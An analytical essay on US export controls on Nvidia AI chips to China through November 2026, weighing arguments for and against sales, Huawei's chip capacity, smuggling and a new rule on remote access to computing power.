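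China's internet regulator responded by summoning Nvidia's representatives over claims that the H20 contained a remote "kill switch". Miller offered three possible reasons on the podcast. The security services might really be afraid of the chip, someone in the government or around Huawei might want Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips instead, or Beijing might be pressing Nvidia to lobby harder in Washington. He thought all three could be true and did not know how much weight to give each.

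In August the administration began to grant the licences, and Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. He also called the H20 an "obsolete" chip that China already had in another form. When Miller asked how the H20 compared with Huawei's products, Heim said Huawei's Ascend 910C could read 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 4 for the H20.

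The licence requirement stayed in place, so the government could still have stopped the sales at any time. Instead, it loosened the limits further in December, when Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip (Miller, 2025, *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*).

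## Should Nvidia's chips be sold to China? Miller and his opponents

The H200 is an H100 with more memory, which it can read at 4.8 terabytes a second, so it is good at both training and inference. When Trump decided to let Nvidia sell it to China, he said the US government would charge a 25% fee. In a Washington Post article that month, Miller wrote that the administration was divided. Some officials had arrived hoping to tighten export controls, while others thought the United States would gain more by selling China as many chips as possible.

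Miller said on the ChinaTalk podcast that both sides want the United States to lead in AI, because countries that come to rely on Chinese models or cloud services will give China more political influence. The two sides disagree about whether America protects its lead by withholding chips or by selling them.

### The case for selling

Huang's main argument, as Quartz sets it out, is that Chinese developers who can't use CUDA will write for another company's chips, and won't come back once they have built their libraries and habits around those chips. He called the controls "a failure" because they gave Chinese companies the motivation and government support to catch up. In October 2025, according to Ma (2025) in Fortune, he warned that policies meant to hurt China can hurt the United States more. In April 2026, he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted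 in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

In Miller's summary, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used the same idea to argue that Nvidia's sales to China slow Huawei's progress, because every Chinese customer who buys from Nvidia is one that Huawei doesn't get. Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to American technology.

Supporters of sales also say that revenue from China pays for American research. This argument was serious when China provided a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, but it is now weak. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales of data-centre chips to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue. Its profit that quarter was 27 times those sales, so it can pay for its research without China.

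Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, objects to the controls on broader grounds in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He argues that they push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so build up the rival that Washington fears. He also thinks controls on computing power can't work without spreading to more and more of the digital economy.

Ben Thompson has argued that selling China chips made by TSMC makes an invasion of Taiwan less likely, because China would have more to lose. Miller replied on the podcast that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and personal computers. China would lose those in a war whatever the United States decided about AI chips. Heim accepted Thompson's argument "on the margin", but did not think it was the main consideration.

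### Who gains at each layer of the tech stack

Miller's Washington Post article analyses the controls by their effect on each layer of the tech stack, which runs from chipmaking tools through chips and cloud computing to AI models. A control on one layer hurts the American companies that sell that layer's products and helps those one layer up. If the United States bans sales of chipmaking tools to China, toolmakers lose customers, but American chip companies face weaker Chinese competitors. If it bans chip sales, Nvidia loses customers, but American cloud companies gain because Chinese data centres have less to offer.

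He used this to explain a change in the industry's politics. Microsoft and Oracle had opposed a Biden-era rule that limited chip sales to more than 150 countries. But in 2025 Microsoft and Amazon supported the Gain AI Act, a bill that would have given Congress 30 days' notice of any sale of high-end AI chips to China and the right to block it. Miller attributed the change to the possibility that Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud divisions would use the best American chips to compete abroad. The White House lobbied against the bill and defeated it, but two senators introduced another to write the chip controls into law.

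Miller also thought the 25% fee was a poor bargain because big technology companies often earn higher margins than that on AI cloud services, and they lose those profits when Chinese rivals take the business. This comparison leaves out Nvidia's own profit on the chip, which is much larger than the fee.

A fuller calculation depends on whether Chinese cloud companies take customers from American ones. Suppose Nvidia and the US government together keep $18,000 of the $30,000 price of a chip. A cloud company that rents the chip out for 30,000 hours at $2 an hour takes in $60,000, and if it keeps 30% of that, it also makes $18,000. If a Chinese company uses the chip to win a customer from an American one, the United States loses the cloud profit and gains nothing on the chip, because the American company would have bought one too. If no American company could have served the customer, the United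 States gains the chip profit. On these numbers, the United States gains overall from sales to China if fewer than half the chips are used to take business from American companies.

That is probably true of cloud computing, because Chinese cloud companies do most of their business at home, where American ones have little. Miller's argument is stronger for AI models, which Chinese developers let anyone in the world download. It is also stronger during a shortage, when a chip sold to China may mean one fewer for an American buyer.

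Mueller agrees that the same companies gain, but he objects to this. He says AI laboratories urged Washington to tighten the controls to protect themselves from competition. Miller's analysis can't settle that complaint, since a policy that raises American cloud profits may also raise prices for everyone who rents computing power. The national security argument for controls does not depend on those profits.

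### Does CUDA create lasting dependence?

On the podcast, Miller raised the main difficulty with the "addiction" strategy. He asked three questions that he called empirical: how dependent Chinese companies were willing to become, how dependent the United States could make them, and whether it could use that dependence later.

Moving away from CUDA was hard in 2025. That August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But it used Ascend chips for inference, where moving is easier. Heim said the big Chinese cloud companies were all buying some Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, because they didn't know when Washington might cut them off.

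This looks more like a large one-time cost than lasting dependence. The cost matters least to companies the size of Alibaba and Tencent, which buy the most chips, and coding agents are reducing it. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it can threaten to stop the sales. Washington stopped them in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, and each time it gave Chinese companies another reason to prepare for the next cutoff.

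Huang's argument is more convincing for countries outside China. If Chinese programmers spend years improving the software for Ascend chips, Huawei can offer buyers in other countries a better product. But it would need enough chips to export, and in 2025 it could not make enough for China.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Lutnick put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips a year. Miller repeated that figure on the podcast and supposed it was right. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 for 2025. Part of the gap may come from how Lutnick and SemiAnalysis treat Huawei's stockpile. Allen reported that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC before the United States found out. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so that stock could supply up to a million chips even if Chinese factories made none.

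The table compares both estimates with a million H20s, the number that Heim said analysts expected Nvidia to sell. It counts all of Huawei's chips as 910Cs, which do about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This overstates Huawei's computing power, because some of the chips were older and slower.

| Supply for one year | Combined computing speed (quintillion 16-bit operations a second) | Combined memory bandwidth (exabytes a second) |
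|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 156 | 0.6 |
| 805,000 Ascend 910Cs | 628 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 H20s | 148 | 4.0 |

For training, a million H20s would have nearly doubled the supply on Lutnick's estimate but added only about a quarter on SemiAnalysis's. For inference, they would have provided more memory bandwidth than Huawei's entire output on either estimate. Heim thought the number of chips mattered much more than their quality, and said that if he could ask for one change, it would be to sell fewer.

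The 910C's rated computing speed is about 79% of the H100's, but Nvidia's B200, the leading chip on sale in August 2025, is nearly three times as fast as the 910C. Heim added that Ascend chips overheat and that their software is still poor. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, and in December 2024 the United States stopped foreign suppliers from selling it to China.

Still, Huawei's output could grow. Miller pointed out that SMIC, China's leading foundry, was using much of its most advanced capacity for smartphone chips. He took this as evidence that Xi Jinping did not see AI as a race that would decide the future. If Xi changed his mind, China could switch that capacity to AI chips fairly quickly, provided it could get enough memory.

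The shortage weakens Sacks's argument. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales give Chinese AI companies extra computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Nvidia's sales would hold Huawei back only once Huawei had chips left over, and by then Chinese companies would need Nvidia less.

### Beijing's response

The case for selling also assumes that China will buy. In his August 2025 Financial Times article *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*, Miller wrote that the return of the H20 looked like a straightforward win for China, yet Beijing ordered an investigation of Nvidia's chips for "loopholes and back doors". American officials' public remarks about the sales had not helped. Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* describes them as practically an admission that the United States was allowing the H20 because it was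 downgraded and would hold Huawei back.

Something similar happened with the H200. The US government began considering licences case by case in January 2026, but when Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May, Nvidia had not sold any, according to Semafor. Huang said soon afterwards that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, eWeek reported. Yet the sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October show that Chinese companies wanted the chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s, which together would have half the computing speed of 200,000 Ascend 910Cs.

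This sequence helps to test the reasons Miller had suggested for Beijing's warnings about the H20: it really feared the chip, it wanted to help Huawei, or it wanted to push Nvidia to lobby harder. Fear alone is a weak explanation, because a government that believed American chips contained a kill switch would be unlikely to let companies buy billions of dollars' worth of a more powerful one. Helping Huawei is a better explanation, since Beijing could restrict imports while Huawei expanded and allow some when Chinese companies ran short of chips. Beijing may also have been bargaining with Washington.

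Mueller is right that Beijing discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips, but this weakens his claim that American controls are building Huawei. He points to a $47 billion state chip fund that China launched in May 2024. It was the third such fund, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. China would have been trying to replace Nvidia anyway. The controls probably had more effect on private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which had bought from Nvidia and had little reason to help a domestic rival until Washington made their supply uncertain.

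### November 2026

Chinese companies also got computing power without licences. Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. Their combined computing speed would exceed that of Huawei's 2025 output by either estimate, although they arrived over several years. The estimate of smuggled chips has a wide margin of error, but even half as many would be a serious failure of enforcement.

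Other Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad. One supplier, the Singapore company Megaspeed, served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid upsetting relations with China.

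Four days after the resignation, the government released a rule on renting computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

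Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total 32 million, so the rule would cover a cluster like the one that trained V3 if a Chinese company rented it abroad. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Operators must add up the chips in linked data centres, which makes it difficult to train a large model by spreading the work across several sites. For inference, Chinese companies could more easily rent smaller amounts from unrelated operators.

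The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts American companies in those countries if the suppliers report the sales. In Miller's terms, this exemption helps American cloud companies against local competitors. The rule also supports Mueller's prediction that the controls would keep spreading, since a Brazilian company with no Chinese customers now needs Washington's permission to buy the chips. But it exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which leaves Chinese shopping and social media companies some access.

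The H200 sales stopped the same week. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News reports that, until then, Nvidia had sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect its 25% as a tariff. This avoided the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. At that rate, sales of $2.4 billion would bring in about $600 million.

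Karat (2026) reports in *The Fall and Resurrection of NVIDIA’s CEO Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's board also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and that its chairman, Harvey Jones, said it did not intend to bring Huang back. But the board reinstated him on 23 November. Webster (2026), in *Welcome to the Trump-Nvidia-China-AI Hyper-Spectacle*, attributes the reversal to Trump's intervention. Huang's return gave supporters of sales back their best-known advocate but did not change the new rule. Any further H200 sales would still need approval in Washington and willing buyers in China. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were proposing to let Congress review chip licences.

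Miller had meanwhile turned to how China might respond. In a Financial Times article, which The Straits Times also ran as *The chip war's next battleground* (2026), he wrote that AI supply chains, from chipmaking tools to the rare earths inside them, would become the main battleground between the United States and China. Trump and Xi had just met in Shenzhen without extending their trade truce, which is due to expire in January 2027.
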